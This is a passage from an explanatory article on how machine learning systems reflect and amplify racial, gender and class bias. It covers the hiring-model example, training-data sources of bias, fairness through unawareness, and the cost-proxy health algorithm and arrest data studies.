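# How machine learning systems reflect and amplify racial, gender and class bias

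## What does it mean for a machine learning system to amplify bias?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a program that judges loan applications, a programmer collects thousands of past applications, notes which borrowers repaid their loans, and uses a statistical procedure to find a rule that fits, rather than writing the rule by hand. The result, called a model, takes the facts of a new case and returns a prediction. Lenders use models to estimate who will default, courts who will be arrested again, and hospitals who will get sick. Employers use them to sort job applications. Chatbots and image generators are also models, fitted to huge collections of text and pictures.

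The training examples come from societies in which race, gender and class have long affected who gets jobs, loans and medical care, and who gets arrested. A rule fitted to those examples can repeat the same patterns. This is usually called algorithmic bias. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines it broadly, as unjust, inaccurate or otherwise unequal results from algorithmic systems along racial, gender or other lines. Birhane traces the idea to philosophers of the 1970s and 1980s who denied that technology is neutral, and to a 1996 paper in which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into preexisting, technical and emergent kinds.

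"Bias" has several meanings. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it consistently errs in the same direction, whether or not anyone is harmed. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, argues that this meaning leaves out much of the problem. It adds systemic bias, where an institution's ordinary procedures favor some groups even if nobody is prejudiced, and human bias, the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use the systems. A model can match its recorded answers perfectly, and so have no statistical bias, but still be unfair because those answers were unfair. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one protected group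 more than others, whatever the intent.

### One hiring model from start to finish

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives the example of a man who hires laboratory technicians and wants an algorithm to predict from a résumé who will be suitable. With some added details, the example illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss bias in machine learning.

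He wants to know who would make a good technician, but no file records that. The files do contain human assessors' ratings of earlier candidates, so he uses those as a stand-in target, a measurable outcome that the model predicts in place of the thing that matters. How well the ratings serve depends on their construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture.

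Next he gathers examples. Each past candidate becomes a row with some inputs (degree, years of experience, postcode, hobbies) and a label, which is the recorded answer, here "suitable" or "unsuitable". The rows the model learns from are its training data. He may leave gender out of the inputs, but a women's college or a two-year career break still carries some of the same information. An input that carries information about race, gender or class without naming it is a proxy feature.

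Suresh and Guttag give the example of a 1,000-row dataset split into 600 rows for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. Training adjusts the model until its predictions differ as little as possible, on average, from the labels. Held-out testing then checks the model's predictions on rows kept out of training. Engineers tend to call the batch of 100 the "validation set", but validation in the wider sense means checking whether the predictions are good enough for a stated use, which held-out testing cannot establish. The test rows carry ratings from the same assessors as the training rows, so if the assessors marked women down, the model does well on the test by marking women down too.

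An average can also hide differences between groups. If three-quarters of the test candidates are men, and the model is right about 95% of the men and 75% of the women, its overall accuracy is 90%. Reporting performance separately for each group, known as disaggregated evaluation, would reveal the gap. This usually also involves the base rate and the false positive rate. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question, such as the share of women whom the assessors rated suitable. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly predicts to have it. Several competing measures of fairness are based on such rates.

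Finally, the lab starts using the model. The model gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, someone picks a cutoff, and candidates above it get interviews. The deployment range (the people, places, times and purposes for which an organization uses a system) may differ greatly from the original 1,000 rows if the lab uses the model in another city, ten years later or for a different job. The people the lab hires later get ratings of their own, which go into the training data for the next version and create a feedback loop. At any point, the maker, the user or an outsider can run an audit, a structured check of the system.

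### Reflecting, amplifying, reinforcing

People who say that such a model "amplifies bias" may mean any of three things. Suppose equal numbers of men and women applied in the past, and the assessors rated 50% of the men and 40% of the women suitable. Now a similar batch of candidates applies.

A model amplifies bias, in the strict sense, when a difference between groups is larger in its outputs than in the data it learned from. Researchers have more than one formula for measuring this. If the model recommends 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the same rates as in its data, it reflects an existing inequality. If it recommends 55% and 35%, it amplifies that inequality. The lab still interviews the same number of people, but the gap doubles from 10 percentage points to 20. One common cause is a cutoff, which can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in who gets selected.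 A model can also shrink the gap, for example by recommending 46% of the men and 44% of the women.

The size of the gap can matter in court. Under the US federal guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues quoted in 2022, enforcement agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The assessors' ratings give a ratio of exactly four-fifths (40 divided by 50 is 0.8), but the amplifying model's ratio is below that threshold, at about 0.64.

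Reinforcement depends on what happens after people act on the model's outputs. Suppose the model only copies the 50/40 split, but the lab follows it for five years and the strongest women in the area hear about this and stop applying. Assessors now rate only 30% of the remaining women suitable. The model never exaggerated the gap in its data, but its use made the later data more unequal. A model that doubles the gap, on the other hand, causes no reinforcement if nobody acts on its outputs.

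Claims that a system reflects, amplifies or reinforces an inequality need different evidence. Showing that it reflects one only requires finding the same pattern in the data and the outputs. Showing amplification requires measuring the pattern in both and comparing them, which outsiders can rarely do for a commercial product because they rarely have the training data. Reinforcement is the hardest to show because it requires a comparison with a world in which nobody used the system, and that world may well be worse if the alternative is a prejudiced assessor.

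"Amplify" is also used more loosely, to mean that a bias reaches more people. Schwartz and colleagues warn that AI can amplify discrimination at a speed and scale that older practices never reached. A biased assessor affects one lab's candidates, while a vendor's model with the same bias could affect most applicants in an industry, even if the gap between men and women is no wider. This worry is reasonable, and it can apply to a system that does not amplify bias in the strict sense.

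### Seven places where harm can enter

A model that only reflects existing bias can also do harm, and Suresh and Guttag put this first on their list of seven sources of harm. They order the list by when each source arises in a model's life cycle. The right-hand column below applies the list to the hiring model.

| Source | What goes wrong | In the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world correctly, and the world is unequal | Few women held technical jobs, because labs used to turn them away |
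| Representation bias | The examples include too few people of some group | Almost no past candidates came from rural colleges |
| Measurement bias | Inputs or labels capture the idea badly, or less well for some groups | Assessors rate the same work lower when a woman did it |
| Aggregation bias | One rule covers groups for whom the same fact means different things | A career break counts equally against new parents and everyone else |
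| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens differences in performance | A smaller, cheaper model loses accuracy mainly on unusual résumés |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people on whom the system will be used | The standard test set consists mostly of men's résumés |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for something other than the problem it was built to solve | Supervisors use the hiring score to set pay |

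Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the categories overlap, but separating them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. In their story, a man notices that his hiring model seldom recommends women. He collects many more women's résumés, but the model still seldom recommends women because the new data has the same flawed labels. His colleague has a model that misses heart attacks in women. She also collects more examples of women, and her model improves because her labels were sound and she had just had too few of them.

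The list also counts against the slogan "bias in, bias out", which Birhane calls a myth, because learning, evaluation and deployment bias can all arise from decisions people make after the data have been collected. Birhane also reports a deeper complaint from scholars who think the phrase "algorithmic bias" is too mild. They argue that it makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical side effect and draws attention away from who has the power to build and impose these systems. The complaint has some merit, but it concerns what to do and whom to hold responsible, and one still has to know whether a given system copies a disparity or enlarges it.

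### Jobs refused and stereotypes spread

In a 2017 lecture reported by Gizmodo, Kate Crawford of Microsoft distinguished two kinds of harm. A lost interview is an allocative harm, in which a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". A system does representational harm when it demeans a group or strengthens a stereotype about it, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan. One kind can lead to the other. Crawford cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. Such advertisements are demeaning in themselves, and they may also lose someone a job if an employer is doing the search.

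Researchers have studied how systems allocate things such as jobs and loans far more than how they portray groups. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) gives two reasons: most high-stakes systems used to be predictive, and each group's share of jobs or loans is easier to count than insults. Chatbots and image generators have made portrayal a larger concern, because their main function is to convey meaning. A credit model describes a person in only one respect, whereas a chatbot may describe any group in any setting, and may also speak as an imagined member of that group.

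Representational harm is hard to measure. One approach counts associations over many outputs, such as how often pictures of women come with words about beauty and pictures of men with words about leadership. Another looks for individual outputs that are demeaning on their own. A group can also be missing from the outputs. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) distinguishes what a system does from its effect on the world. A tally of stereotyped sentences measures what the system does, but not whether readers come to think less of anyone.

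Whether a system amplifies bias depends on the baseline it is compared with. For the hiring model, the baseline is the assessors' ratings. The baseline is harder to choose for an image generator that draws engineers. It might be the training pictures, the real share of women in the profession, or an even split, and the same output could count as amplifying, faithful or corrective depending on the choice. Engelmann and Susser doubt that any standard of accuracy is adequate, because the boundaries of groups shift, nobody has clear authority to say what misrepresents them, and an accurate picture can still help to keep a group subordinate. They would rather ask whether a depiction hinders people from taking part in society as equals. That is probably the better moral question, but it is very hard to quantify, so experiments that claim to measure amplification still have to pick a baseline and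 say which one they used.

### How race, gender and class are recorded

Any comparison between groups requires a record of who belongs to which group, and these categories are less fixed than they appear in a dataset. US census takers once assigned people a race by looking at them. According to AAPOR's *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025), people began to identify their own race when the census switched to forms they filled in themselves, and since 2000 they have been able to choose more than one. In March 2024 the government revised the federal standard again. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the revision merged race and ethnicity into one question and added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category. Until then, the federal government had classified people of that background as white,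 so older datasets cannot be used to measure how a model treats them.

The Adult dataset, an extract of US census records, is one of the most popular for testing fairness methods. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) notes that the dataset records sex as male or female and race in five categories, which studies typically collapse into white and non-white. Photographs don't come with race labels, and skin tone is a poor substitute. Schwartz and colleagues point out that people of several ethnicities can share a skin type, and that skin types vary widely within one racial category.

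Class is harder to measure than race or gender. Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024), in *Impoverished Language Technology*, calculate that race or gender takes one data point, while a proper measure of socioeconomic status takes at least four questions about things such as education, income, occupation and family, and that many people find these questions intrusive. They found only 20 papers on the subject in the main archive of language-technology research. Nine of those used income as a measure, and one used restaurant prices. Income alone is a doubtful measure of class, because a retired professor and a young plumber may have the same income.

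Researchers seldom study class bias, and the difficulty of measuring class is only part of the reason. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examined 280 uses of 36 datasets in 142 publications and found that the data often included socioeconomic status, but researchers seldom treated it as a protected trait. Often they were already using it for something else. Many models predict wealth or income, which is the standard task for the Adult dataset, and others use it as an ordinary input, as in credit scoring. Simson and colleagues also blame the common belief that people earn their wealth or poverty, which makes unequal treatment by class look like fair judgment of merit. Legal protection is also inconsistent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights forbids distinctions by property and social origin, but according to Simson and colleagues, EU hiring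 rules cover neither, and the only related protection in US fair-lending rules is for people who receive public assistance. *SocioEval* (2026), which introduces a test for class bias in language models, still describes the subject as significantly underexplored.

A hiring model can sort candidates by class even when its data has no class column, because postcode, school, accent and turns of phrase can all indicate class. Without records of candidates' class, nobody can notice that this is happening. In the United States, employers' records of workers' race and sex may also become scarcer. McAfee & Taft's *EEOC seeks to rescind EEO-1 reporting requirements* explains that, for nearly 60 years, private employers with 100 or more workers generally had to report their workforce each year by race, ethnicity, sex and job category, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used the figures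 to look for discrimination. In December 2026, Hsu's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026) reported that the commission had voted 2–1 to end the requirement. It is unclear how many employers will keep such records voluntarily.

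## How do social inequalities get into training data?

A dataset can carry inequality into a model even when every entry is correct. It can also leave people out, pick up stereotypes from ordinary writing, or contain labels from people who misjudged what they saw. These problems often occur together, but more data helps with only some of them.

### Correct records of unequal decisions

Suresh and Guttag illustrate historical bias with an image search. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Image results for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have matched that share, but Google changed its results to show more women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a relevant variable depending on a sensitive trait when "in principle it should not". Applying this definition requires a value judgment that no statistical test can settle.

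Amazon's hiring tool became a standard example of how social inequalities get into training data. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project based on accounts from five people familiar with it. The team started work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from about 50,000 terms in résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the tool did not treat men and women equally. It lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. It favored verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers neutralized the terms they had found, but could not guarantee that the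 models would not sort by gender in some other way. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

A shortage of women among past applicants would not by itself teach a model to penalize the word "women's". If 900 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired half of each, the word would be rare but would carry no information about who got hired. A model learns to penalize the word if the company hired women at a lower rate than men, or if engineers had it score new résumés by their similarity to old ones. Dastin does not report what outcome Amazon's models predicted, so either is possible.

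The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and by the end its results were close to random. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", though the company did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up gender from the records of a male-dominated industry, but weak evidence about harm, since nobody has established that any particular woman was denied a job because of the tool.

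### Groups with few examples

Training usually tries to make the average error small, and an average gives each group a weight equal to its share of the examples. If a minority makes up 5% of the data, then

average error = 0.95 × (error on the majority) + 0.05 × (error on the minority).

Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the training data, and one version of a model makes 1 percentage point fewer errors on the majority than another version but 15 points more on the minority. Its average error rate is still lower, by 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2 points, so training selects that version. The minority's error rate would have to be more than 19 points higher to outweigh a one-point improvement for the majority.

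A model also has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small. With 50 examples instead of 950, an estimate of any pattern specific to that group is more than four times as uncertain. As Suresh and Guttag point out, this can happen even if the sample matches the population, because a group that is 5% of the population is then 5% of the data. The shortage causes problems when the groups differ in a way that matters for the task. If the same patterns hold for both groups, the model can learn them from the majority's examples.

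The sample used for training often does not match the population. Data from smartphone apps miss poorer and older people, and credit files contain little information about people who have rarely borrowed. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a 2017 study in which a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognizing a "bridegroom" in pictures from India and Pakistan than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

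Newer and much larger collections have similar gaps. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 collections of language model training text for African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, and only 0.0009% in a baseline collection of educational pages. These figures depend on an automatic classifier built for tweets, and the real share may be lower. Three native speakers read a sample of the texts it had picked out of one collection and found recognizable features of the dialect in fewer than half.

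The texts that do get in can be poor examples of the dialect. In the filtered version of that collection, the readers judged that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating it on social media. About 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which differ from how most people talk to a chatbot. The readers also marked about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no more often than they would have by chance, so that figure is unreliable.

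### Associations in ordinary text

A model can learn a stereotype even if nobody makes a biased decision or leaves anyone out. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) demonstrated this with word embeddings, a language technology older than today's chatbots. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers used ready-made embeddings with 300 numbers per word, computed from 840 billion words of web text.

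They modeled their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In place of reaction time they used cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. To test names for pleasantness, they first calculated a score for each name *w*:

*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to the pleasant words − average similarity of *w* to the unpleasant words.

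They then compared two sets of names, *X* and *Y*:

effect size = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all the names.

If one set averaged 0.05, the other −0.01, and the standard deviation was 0.04, the effect size would be 0.06 ÷ 0.04 = 1.5. The maximum effect size is 2, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. To check whether chance could explain a result, the researchers split the words at random many times and counted how often the difference was as big.

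| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names pleasant, African American names unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with math, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

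The table shows that each association was present in the text and pointed the same way as in people. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because the first measures variation among people and the second measures variation among words. The third row therefore doesn't show that the embeddings were more sexist than people.

They also tested names from an experiment in which economists answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than those with African American names. In the embeddings, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28 depending on the word list. A hiring program built on these embeddings would have had this association available, though the result does not show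 that any program used it.

Some associations in the embeddings were accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of an occupation's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in it. The same arithmetic also recovers the association of African American names with unpleasantness, and nothing in the numbers distinguishes the fact from the prejudice. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concluded in an earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that people can recognize prejudice only by its harmful consequences, so no algorithm can remove it without someone's knowledge of the society concerned.

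Until recently it was hard to say how much of a model's bias came from such associations, because few large datasets recorded who appeared in them. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than their numbers would predict. The researchers then counted how often men and women appeared with particular terms. A straight-line fit to these counts explained 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the pictures: CLIP, which matches images to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. The software agreed with human annotators on race only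 moderately well, though about as well as two humans agreed with each other.

### The people who attach the labels

Many datasets get their labels from people who are paid a small amount for each example. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two sets of tweets, about 25,000 and 100,000, that such workers had labeled for toxic language. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was written in African American English. In the smaller set, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

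A classifier trained on those labels wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, so someone who checked only accuracy by group would have concluded that it worked better for Black users. On a different collection of tweets, it marked those by self-identified African Americans as offensive 1.5 times as often as others. An existing commercial tool made a similar error, rating "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless sentence in the dialect, 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

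The correlation alone does not prove that the workers were at fault, because the smaller dataset began with a search for terms from a hate-speech list and may have picked up unusually coarse tweets in one dialect. Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and new workers. Some saw only the tweet, while others were also told its likely dialect. On a scale from 0 (not offensive to anyone) to 1 (offensive), the average rating of tweets in African American English fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers were told the dialect. The tweets were the same, so the difference must come from the readers. Part of the drop may reflect a wish not to seem prejudiced among the workers, three-quarters of whom were white.

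*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts in African American English as racist, but that the annotators' race made no difference to those ratings. Racial bias also appears across datasets. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets in 2019 and found racial bias in all five.

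Chatbot makers also rely on human judgments. They often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score a chatbot's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on conversations in mainstream English and on the same conversations translated into African American English. The models' scores matched the preferred answer about 4 percentage points less often in the translated versions, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

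The translations came from software, though, and native speakers had rated the output of one of its two parts only moderately natural. All 17 models gave lower scores to the machine-translated answers. On human-written pairs of texts, nine models scored African American English significantly higher and six scored it lower. Awkward translation may therefore explain some of the apparent bias against the dialect. The experiment does not show that the accuracy gap comes from the annotators.

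### Why deleting the race or gender column fails

An obvious precaution is to remove race or gender from the inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. It usually fails because other inputs act as proxies for the removed ones. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people, all equally able, have applied to the laboratory that hires technicians, and assessors rated 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white applicants suitable. The city is segregated, with 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white applicants living on the north side. The same percentages went to Lincoln High. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that postcode and school are unrelated within each race and that the assessors reacted only to race.

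| Postcode and school | Black applicants | White applicants | Share rated suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| North side, Lincoln High | 320 | 20 | 41% |
| North side, another school | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| South side, Lincoln High | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| South side, another school | 20 | 320 | 59% |

The lab deletes the race column and trains a model on postcode and school. The model's best possible prediction is the share in the right-hand column. In the first row, 94% of the 340 applicants are Black, and in the last row, 94% of the 340 are white, so postcode and school still indicate race almost always correctly for 680 of the 1,000 people. If the lab interviews everyone in the top-scoring row, it interviews 64% of the white applicants and 4% of the Black applicants.

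Deleting the column narrowed the gap in average scores from 20 points to about 11. It also moved 340 interviews from white applicants to Black applicants, but the other 480 Black applicants still got none.

Postcode and school are enough to guess race correctly for 80% of these applicants, and a third clue of the same strength would raise that to about 90%. Real datasets have many more clues. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly more common among American women. One such visit is only weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history makes it much easier to guess. Models can also predict gender from photographs of the retina with very high accuracy. A model that used the deleted column will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining data when retrained.

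A stricter policy would also delete proxy features. A course from MIT OpenCourseWare lists college and hometown as examples, but an employer may have good reasons to consider a candidate's college. Removing information can also hurt the people the policy is meant to protect. The textbook notes that the right medication sometimes depends on factors that correlate with race, and *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) cites the criticism that unawareness can make predictions worse for every group.

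### Would more or cleaner data solve the problem?

More data is the right remedy when a group has too few examples, provided that the new examples come from that group and are labeled soundly. A larger dataset may not help otherwise. Girrbach and colleagues cite two studies that found more bias with a 2-billion-picture collection than with the 400-million-picture collection it succeeded. More data also doesn't correct historical bias. Another ten years of résumés from the same industry would have given Amazon a more precise estimate of the same pattern.

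Removing offensive text from a dataset can make an underrepresented group even scarcer in it. In one of the collections that Deas and colleagues studied, a word filter removed many stereotyped and inappropriate texts, as its makers intended, but it also made every grammatical feature of African American English rarer. Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English.

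Engineers can also rebalance a dataset by repeating or dropping pictures until men and women appear equally often with each object. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) explains that this falls short because a model can still infer gender from combinations of objects, or from details that nobody labeled, such as color. The researchers blanked out the people in test pictures and counted how often a model guessed "man" or "woman" from the surroundings. They then compared the more common guess with the other, where a ratio of 1 would be ideal. For one model the ratio was 6.3 with the original data, 3.8 after repeating pictures and 2.0 after dropping them, and both methods made the model worse at recognizing objects. When the researchers instead used an image generator to paint men and women into the same scenes, the ratio fell to 1.1 with almost no loss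 of accuracy. But this method depends on swapping the person and leaving everything else alone, which no one can do with a career history.

Researchers have tried subtracting unwanted associations from word embeddings, but Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber's *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites evidence that the biases remain after this subtraction. Narayanan, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, advises against trying to sanitize language and would rather have developers state explicitly which uses of its associations are acceptable.

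Fixing flawed labels requires better labeling rather than more of the same. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, telling annotators about dialect reduced the bias but did not show what an unbiased rating would be. Researchers can also leave the labels alone and change the training. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to detect toxic language while suppressing signs of dialect, which substantially reduced its false positives on African American English with little loss in performance. This method works when researchers already know which group the labels are biased against and can detect its members in the data.

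## What goes wrong when a system predicts a stand-in for what matters?

Developers choose what a model predicts, and they usually settle for something an institution already records. Such records often reflect the institution's behavior as much as the person's condition. Suresh and Guttag give the example of using prescribed pain medication as a stand-in for pain. A prescription depends on both how much pain the patient is in and whether the doctor believes the patient.

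For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose the targets their models predict. Most made do with the data they had. They wanted a target that measured the right thing but was also simple, cheap to obtain, usable in other settings and easy for a model to predict. If a model predicted one target badly, they might swap it for another. This is sensible engineering, but a model can predict the new target accurately even if that target is a poor measure of what matters.

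### Spending in place of illness

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had access that outsiders rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and to the patients' later health records.

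The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anemia than white patients with the same risk scores.

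The algorithm was biased because it predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Black patients also have less trust in the health system, and doctors may treat them differently.

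The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care for Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average, and care for white patients $34,059. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. This score was roughly calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness, so anyone who checked it only against costs would have found little wrong.

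A simplified example shows why. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition in one group and $1,500 in another, and enrolls anyone whose predicted costs reach $8,000. The number of conditions a patient needs to qualify is:

- in the first group, 8,000 ÷ 2,000 = 4
- in the second group, 8,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 5.3

A patient in the first group with four conditions gets in, but a patient in the second group with five conditions does not, because their predicted costs are only $7,500. A more accurate cost model would not fix this, because the difference in spending between the groups is real.

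Simple averages also hid the problem. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 18% of the patients flagged for the program, which was meant for the sick. Their care also cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients. These figures could make the system look generous to Black patients because they leave out how much sicker those patients were, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2.

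### What happened when the target changed

To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of flagged patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No retrained model achieved this increase, although it is often quoted as the effect of fixing the algorithm.

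In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
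| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have justified any of these targets, and all three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

Doctors made the final enrollment decisions, but they corrected very little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

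The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sold the product, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied, correctly, that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do," but hospitals were using it to find people who needed care.

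The new target, a count of chronic conditions, also has a weakness because it largely counts diagnoses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that medical data miss illness in people who have trouble getting care. Black patients at the hospital had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so the real gap in illness may have been wider than 26%.

### Arrest in place of offending

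Many courts use scores that are supposed to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The training data usually records whether a defendant was arrested again, so it misses people who reoffend without getting caught and counts people arrested by mistake as reoffenders.

There is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offenses, where police go looking for violations. Some researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime, which they expect to be less biased. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was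 large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

Geography explained most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

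A model trained on arrests for assault could underestimate reoffending by Black people relative to white people, the reverse of the error expected for drug crimes. At least four-fifths of assaults involved an offender and a victim of the same race, so a low arrest rate in Memphis means that many Black victims there see nobody arrested. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into these cases, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. The data exclude unreported crimes, and some police agencies may not have submitted all their cases.

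An unreliable target also makes accuracy hard to judge. In the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object for this reason to using rearrests to measure how much fairness adjustments would reduce accuracy (*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*).

### When extra information makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a model is trained to predict a stand-in, adding inputs can make it worse at predicting what matters. Developers often include every input they have because they expect the useless ones to have little effect.

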